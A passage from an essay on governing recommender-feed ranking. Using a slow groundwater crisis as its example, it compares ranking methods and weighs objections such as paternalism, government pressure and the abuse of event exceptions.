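If the feed follows behaviour, she will probably see none. Suppose users open 1% of posts about groundwater and 4% of other posts. The groundwater posts will then rank too low for most people to reach, and the system will gather little data on who might care. Liberal theory does include a safeguard, the "burglar alarm" standard, which Helberger takes from the political scientist John Zaller. Under this standard, the media must alert people to acute problems but need not keep everyone informed about everything. A slowly falling water level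 may not count as acute on any given day, so the media might not alert people until the wells run dry.

If the feed mirrors public priorities, what it shows depends on the survey question. Perhaps 1% of residents would name groundwater as the region's biggest problem, which would justify about six posts a month. But if residents read an article about the wells and rated its importance to society, as Meese and Herbertson propose, most might rate it highly. Meese and Herbertson expect some people to call stories important without finding them engaging. Their method therefore suits slow crises better than the usual question about the biggest problem. But people can rate hundreds of stories as important, so the operator still has to choose among them.

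Ranking by scale and severity has the opposite problem. Suppose the operator scores each story like this:

score = people affected × severity from 0 to 10 × probability

The groundwater crisis, with a severity of 5 and a probability of 0.6, scores 6 million. A flood with a severity of 8 that has just hit 20,000 people scores 160,000. The groundwater crisis would lead the feed every day for eight years, and people would soon stop reading about it.

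The operator could reduce the score for harms that are further in the future. Cutting it by 10% for each year of delay lowers the groundwater score to about 2.6 million, which still ranks first. Halving it each year lowers the groundwater score to about 23,000, which puts the flood first. Neither rate is obviously right, and a vague instruction to rank "what matters most" would leave the language model to apply an undisclosed rate.

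A better approach is to score what is new in each story and whether readers can act on it. The feed could show one post when new measurements come out, several in the weeks before the council votes on water limits, and few in between. The declared range would allow three to 12 posts a month, and the operator could exceed it before the vote if it gave the vote as the reason. But if local newspapers ignored the wells, a range based on their coverage would keep the subject out of the feed. An operator who uses news coverage as the reference agenda should therefore reserve perhaps one post in 50 for serious problems that the news neglects, and tell users why those posts appear.

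### Objections to the clauses

Some people will call such clauses paternalistic. Helberger cites the view that expecting everyone to keep up with the news demands too much of them. The charge of paternalism applies most to ranking by severity, where the operator's judgement can override what a user wants to see. Lazar acknowledges that judging what is good for other people means placing yourself above them.

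Most of the clauses restrict the operator and leave the user free. A resident who does not want to read about groundwater could set its share to zero. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest that any system that allocates attention might be called manipulative, but some systems go further than others. Helberger's participatory recommender might nudge a reader of celebrity news towards politics, which is a deliberate attempt to change her habits. Such a nudge needs a notice and a working way to refuse it. The operator could also ask each new user to choose a mix at the start.

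Government pressure is a more serious concern. Lazar writes that states are often the biggest threat to fair public communication, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues discuss the risk that governments could use value-based ranking to force values on their populations. A published range for news about protests would give officials an exact number to attack. They could demand that a platform lower it from 6% to 2%, and the platform could comply without deleting any posts.

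The log offers some protection if it also records government requests and the operator's responses. It would help least where the government can punish the operator for publishing these records. In that case, it may be safer to publish only the method and give the ranges to independent researchers abroad.

The clauses should be voluntary commitments, with each company choosing its own standard, because a law that set the ranges would let whoever controlled the government change every feed at once. In the United States, such a law would also face a constitutional challenge. *First Amendment Governance* discusses *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case in which platforms argued that state laws on content moderation violated their freedom of expression. The court gave some guidance on what governments may do, but decided the case on what a challenge to a whole law requires. A company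 could still withdraw voluntary clauses, as Meta did with its rule on political posts, but at least the withdrawal would be public.

The remaining objection is that the mix of news changes. An earthquake may go from almost no coverage to 40% of it overnight. If the reference agenda is current news coverage, the earthquake's share of it will rise too, and a feed with 50% earthquake news will have a ratio of only 1.25. If the reference is last year's survey, the feed will immediately fall outside its range, and the operator will have to write a sentence giving the earthquake as the reason.

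The exception for events is easy to abuse. For example, an operator who wanted more crime news could always cite a burglary, because one happens every day in a large city. The clause should require evidence from outside the platform, such as a rise in recorded crime or in coverage by several independent newspapers. Each explanation should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless the operator renews it with new evidence.
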